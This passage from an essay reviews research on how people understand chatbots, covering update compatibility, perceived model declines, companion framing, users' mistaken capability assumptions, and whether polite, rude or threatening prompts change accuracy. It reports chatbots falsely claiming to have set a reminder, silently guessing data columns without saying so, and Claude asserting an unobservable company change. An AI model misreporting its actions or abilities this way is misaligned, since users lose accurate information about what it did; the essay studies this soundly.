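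Suppose the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one on 85. The new model gets 68 of the original 80 right and 17 of the 20 that the old model got wrong. It makes 12 new errors, and its compatibility score is 68/80, or 0.85. Suppose also that users are paid as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, gaining 4 cents for accepting a right answer, losing 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and getting nothing for working out the case alone. A user who knows exactly where the old model fails accepts its answers to the 80 cases and works out the other 20.

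| Model | Accuracy | Compatibility with the old model | Earnings if the user's habits stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | – | $3.20 |
| New, with 12 new errors | 85% | 0.85 | $0.80 |
| New, with no new errors | 85% | 1 | $3.20 |

With the 12 new errors, someone who knew nothing about the model and accepted every answer would earn $1.00, which is more than the experienced user now earns by relying on what they know about it.

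In the experiment, online workers judged 150 objects with help from an AI called Marvin, and saw the result each time. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If it did, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn where it failed.

Ordinary training does not protect against this. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. They proposed penalising errors during training on cases the old model had got right. This improves compatibility, but a large penalty can reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the penalty to individual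 users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

Chatbot users similarly learn which tasks to delegate and how to word their requests. After GPT-5's release, many Reddit users complained that it had broken their writing and coding workflows. Some of them may really have been getting worse results but mistakenly concluded that the model was less capable.

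### Why the question is hard to settle

Chance alone produces many apparent declines. Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of tasks, and a developer gives it 20 a week. It will complete 13 or fewer in about 9% of weeks, even though nothing has changed. Among 10,000 such developers, nearly 900 would see a result that low in any given week, and those who post about it will find others who just had the same experience.

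A real decline can also be too small for one person to detect. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a developer would need about 1,500 tasks before the change and 1,500 after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. By then the work would probably have changed too, since people who do well with an agent tend to give it harder jobs. One Hacker News commenter suggested that models seem to get worse because users run out of tasks the models are good at. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* raises the possibility that flaws stand out more once a model no longer seems magical.

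Users rarely have the records that would help them check. Claude Code deletes session logs after a few weeks by default, so many people who suspected a decline had only their memories of earlier sessions for comparison. They also can't see which server handled a request or every instruction the product adds to it. The analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude, which replied that Anthropic had reduced the default depth of reasoning everywhere, including on its website. Claude could not have observed this, and the postmortem does not list the website among the affected products.

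The company has far more data, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer, and its data can be misleading. In 2026, many Anthropic staff used different versions of Claude Code from the public, which InfoQ (2026) gives as one reason they missed the problems. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the product's instructions more broadly, and introduce risky changes gradually.

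Outsiders could run a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals and publish every result. They would have to use the product itself, since tests through the API would have shown nothing wrong with Claude in March 2026. Even then, they would have missed the caching bug unless they had left each session idle for an hour.

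## How beliefs about chatbots pass between users

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 87% had heard of chatbots, up from 72% in August 2024, but 51% did not use them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). At least 38% had therefore heard of chatbots without using them. Chatbot users also exchange tips and explanations, as when Reddit users warned one another that Anthropic would weaken Claude. A false belief can spread this way, though people can also arrive at the same one separately.

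### Checking other users' explanations

*Evaluating What Others Say* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inaccurate comments from other users distort a person's mental model. The study used an IBM system that turns a sentence into a small automation program. For example, if someone asked for an email whenever a person registers for an event, the system would draw a diagram connecting the registration app to Gmail.

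The researchers selected 12 comments that earlier users had written about how the system worked, and asked its engineers which were correct. In one of the false comments, a user recommended using the passive voice, although the system handled active and passive sentences equally well.

The 39 participants, all online workers, first tried the system and rated their agreement with ten statements about it from 1 to 7. They then did three tasks, which differed between groups:

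- **Comments only (11 people).** Participants read a comment, judged whether it was correct, and edited it to make it more accurate and useful to others.
- **Comments and testing (15 people).** Participants did the same, but before editing they tried three sentences of their own on the system and judged the comment again.
- **No comments (13 people).** Participants used the system to build the same programs, then wrote a comment of their own.

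Nobody learned whether a comment was correct. At the end, everyone rated the ten statements again. In the table, a higher score means a more accurate mental model.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Incorrect comments written | Willingness to share them (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 4.83 | 4.66 | 10 of 33 | 4.21 |
| Comments and testing | 4.51 | 4.99 | 17 of 45 | 5.29 |
| No comments | 4.58 | 4.68 | 12 of 39 | 6.05 |

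False comments did no measurable harm, since the number of correct comments a participant happened to read made no significant difference to their score. But only 26 people read comments, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants had also tried the system beforehand, and each comment came from a single stranger. According to Do and colleagues, a comment might have more influence if it came from an expert or if many people repeated it.

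They also suggest that participants were good at recognising false comments, but their figures offer little support for this. Participants judged 55 of 78 comments correctly at first, largely because they accepted most of what they read, including 39 of the 44 true comments and 18 of the 34 false ones. 69% of participants misjudged at least one of their three comments, which is about the share expected if the errors were spread among them at random.

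Testing led to better mental models than reading comments alone, though the advantage over the group without comments was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). People mainly got better at knowing which apps and words the system recognised, which they could check by changing a word. They found it harder to see from the system's diagrams how it divided up a sentence.

However, testing did not make people significantly better at judging the comments. Only four of the 15 changed a judgement, while average confidence rose from 5.31 to 5.98. Some participants may have tried only sentences that fitted the comment, which would make a false comment look correct.

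A third of the comments that participants wrote were incorrect, and testing did not reduce that share. The most common edit was to reword the original comment, which leaves any mistake in place for the next user. Compared with people who had read no comments, those who had read comments without testing them were significantly less willing to share their own, but those who had tested them were not. Testing may therefore encourage people to pass on an explanation without making it more accurate.

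### Presenting a model as a companion

Beliefs also spread through advertising and news. Lin cites evidence that computer science papers increasingly describe AI in human terms and that news coverage amplifies this language. The headlines about Grok's apology used similar language. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such messages change what people believe.

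A November 2024 experiment randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how a model predicts the next word, another described practical uses such as summarising text, and the third presented models as companions that might genuinely connect with people. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

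The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but hardly differed for bodily capacities such as tiredness. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating its content.

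The video about word prediction did not reliably lower the ratings, so an accurate explanation did not remove beliefs people already had. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47).

Nine months later, the companion video had the same effect in a new group of 604 people. This time, everyone also answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model that got half of them wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. Some people rated the model's capacities before the questions and others afterwards. Among those who had seen the companion video, the people who gave their ratings afterwards rated cognitive capacities lower (5.41 against 5.83). Seeing the model's answers seems to have weakened the video's effect somewhat.

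The videos made little difference to how often people followed Theta's answers, except that people who had watched the video about word prediction were less likely to follow answers that contradicted themselves. Believing that a model has more of a mind did not mean trusting it more. In the first study, people who saw the companion video trusted models' output less than people who saw the video about practical uses.

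The researchers measured beliefs in the same session as the video, so the effect may not last. They also measured how beliefs changed but didn't check whether the beliefs were accurate. For example, whether a chatbot can "remember things" depends on what the product stores.

### What programmers assume a chatbot can do

People's requests can reveal what they believe about a chatbot. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and handled only text. It could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

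In the expanded 2026 version of the study, language models screened 11,429 conversations containing Python code. The researchers then read the likely cases and removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, which left 754. In 450 of these, the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. The researchers sorted the assumptions into eight kinds, and some conversations contained more than one.

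| What the user seemed to assume | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who repeated it in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| It works as a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 | – | – |
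| It can use the user's own computer | 7 | – | – |
| It knows the latest software versions | 6 | 0% | – |
| It has a command to clear the conversation | 5 | 0% | – |

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. The true share is probably higher, because the screening will have missed some cases. But some users may only have been testing what the chatbot could do.

Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". The researchers searched for typical refusal phrases, so they missed gentler corrections. They describe four other kinds of response but did not count them. The chatbot sometimes answered with a caveat or substituted another task, such as writing a program to draw the requested picture. It also sometimes attempted a calculation without mentioning that it had no calculator, or falsely reported success, such as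 by telling a user it had set a reminder.

One user asked a chatbot for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a web address. The chatbot couldn't open the address, so it guessed the column names in its code. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to make sure the dataset contained those columns, but never mentioned that it had guessed them. Someone who believed the chatbot had read the page would now suspect the data.

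A silent workaround is just as uninformative when it succeeds. When another user asked for code for a well-known dataset about *Titanic* passengers, the chatbot got the column names right, presumably because they were common in its training data. A user who thought it had opened the file would have expected the same result. Such users can't learn from either success or failure that the chatbot can't read web pages. They would learn this directly from a refusal, and they would easily notice a missing picture.

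The repeated requests fit this explanation. Of 144 users who seemed to expect web access, 26 did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for images or other non-text output did so again. But O'Brien and colleagues identified users by internet address, which only roughly identifies a person. People who were refused may also have stopped using the chatbot, so they would not appear again even if they kept the belief. The researchers also did not count requests for pictures if the user seemed content with a program instead, which makes refusals look more common in that category.

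The logs don't show where users got these beliefs. Some may have come from accurate reports about a different product. In 2023, OpenAI gave paying subscribers a version of GPT-4 that could run Python. A subscriber could correctly tell a colleague that the chatbot runs code, and the colleague might then wrongly believe the same of the free chatbot in this study. O'Brien and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said they learned what a tool can do partly from other users. Asking the chatbot was also unreliable, because its replies sometimes described abilities it didn't have.

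### Tips, threats and politeness

Users also advise each other to offer a chatbot a tip, threaten it or say "please". Such advice is often based on the assumption that a model, like a person, tries harder when it has a reason to. People can follow the advice without believing this. According to YouGov, 35% of respondents always or often say "please" and "thank you" to AI assistants, but many may do so out of habit.

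Studies have supported opposite advice about being polite to chatbots. A 2024 study by Yin and colleagues found that impolite requests often led to worse results. But Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reported that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the request was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. They used only 50 questions, so the difference amounted to two.

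Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in a larger study with the same title, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points. They also tried seven tones on 570 other questions, with four models. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for five of these tones.

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
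| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

Threatening to destroy the model made three of the four models less accurate, by up to 11 points, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3 points more accurate. That gain was statistically significant, but the test compared repeated runs on the same questions, so it doesn't show that threats would help with other questions. No tone was best for every model, and a user who learned from one model that tone hardly matters would be wrong about another.

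Averages can also hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each one 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers compared these two versions by how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, and most of the time. Only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference, in favour of "please".

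On individual questions, however, the wording could matter a great deal. GPT-4o's accuracy on one question was 61 percentage points higher with one version, and on another question it was 63 points higher with the other version. The researchers could not tell in advance from the questions which version would work better. The differences may not come from politeness, since the researchers did not test whether equally small changes with no social meaning have similar effects.

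These swings could help the advice spread. Someone who adds "please" and gets a better answer may have seen a real improvement on that question, and can honestly recommend the trick. People who find that it does nothing have less to report. A user would have to try both versions on many questions to find that the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

Offers of money do no better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) told 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that they would earn money for each correct answer on eight tasks from experimental economics. The offer had no detectable effect. The models were already almost perfect at some tasks, such as adding three numbers, but they had plenty of room to improve on others, such as Sudoku, where they solved only 25% of the puzzles on average without the offer.

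*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards that models seem to prefer. When researchers offer a model pairs of outcomes, its choices form a consistent ranking. But none of the models reliably produced better work when offered a highly ranked outcome as a reward.

A model's own statements can nevertheless seem to confirm the advice. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made the models more likely to choose that task over another, but its effect on their work varied between models. A user who asked a chatbot whether a tip would help might therefore get an encouraging answer that predicts little about the result. Telling the models that a task was pointless had a more consistent effect and made their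 work worse.

### What the public thinks happens after a question

A common belief about chatbots is that they look up their answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, which asked what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
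| Guesses which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes on an answer written by a person in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better than the public as a whole: 44% chose the database answer and 27% chose the answer about predicting words. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means making things up (49% versus 52%). Using a chatbot evidently doesn't teach people how it works, perhaps because a correct answer looks the same whether it comes from a database or a model.

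Some people may combine several pictures of where a chatbot's answers come from. For *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues interviewed 16 people who regularly used chatbots to search for information. Participants could imagine the source as both a mass of unstructured text and an organised database. A survey that allows only one answer would miss such combinations.

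The database answer is also less wrong for a chatbot that searches the web before it replies, though the model still composes the reply. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that belief in a database leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, since databases normally contain facts that someone entered, but the analysis doesn't compare how much people with different beliefs trust the answers.

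### Sceptical slogans that outlast their targets

The slogan "just autocomplete" starts from the survey's correct answer, that a chatbot predicts words. Lin lists the slogan among six misconceptions that each contain some truth. Some are dismissive of language models, and others portray them as too human.

| Misconception | What is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots" | Their initial training is to predict the next token | Later training and tools change what the whole system can do |
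| They give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely | Prompts, settings and search can produce unusual results |
| They only repeat memorised text | They sometimes reproduce passages | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | Conversations don't change the model's weights during use | A product may store information separately |
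| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task doesn't show that a system has beliefs or intentions |

Several of the slogans came from more careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad criticism that covered the sources of training data and the harms of human-like text. "A blurry JPEG" of the web was an analogy with image compression. People repeated these phrases without the arguments, and the phrases became general accounts of what language models are.

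A slogan about a model can also become misleading when companies build a more capable product around the model. Lin cites a test in which adding search results made GPT-4 between 32.6% and 49% more accurate on factual questions, without changing the model. Someone who learned that chatbots have no information from after their training date would be right about the model alone but wrong about the product with search.

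Lin finds traces of such ideas in publishers' rules for authors. In April 2026, the Association for Psychological Science still warned that some models learn only from content published before a particular date and so give an incomplete picture. This is weak evidence of a misconception, because the warning is true of some models and checking for missing research is good advice anyway. The association and the publisher SAGE both provide a clearer example in their rules, which state that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The statement names no task, system or date, so readers can't tell what evidence would show that it was out of date.

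Dismissive slogans can also keep people from seeing such evidence. Someone who believes that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" may never give it a difficult task, like the manager in Dreyfuss and Raux's model who never uses the AI.
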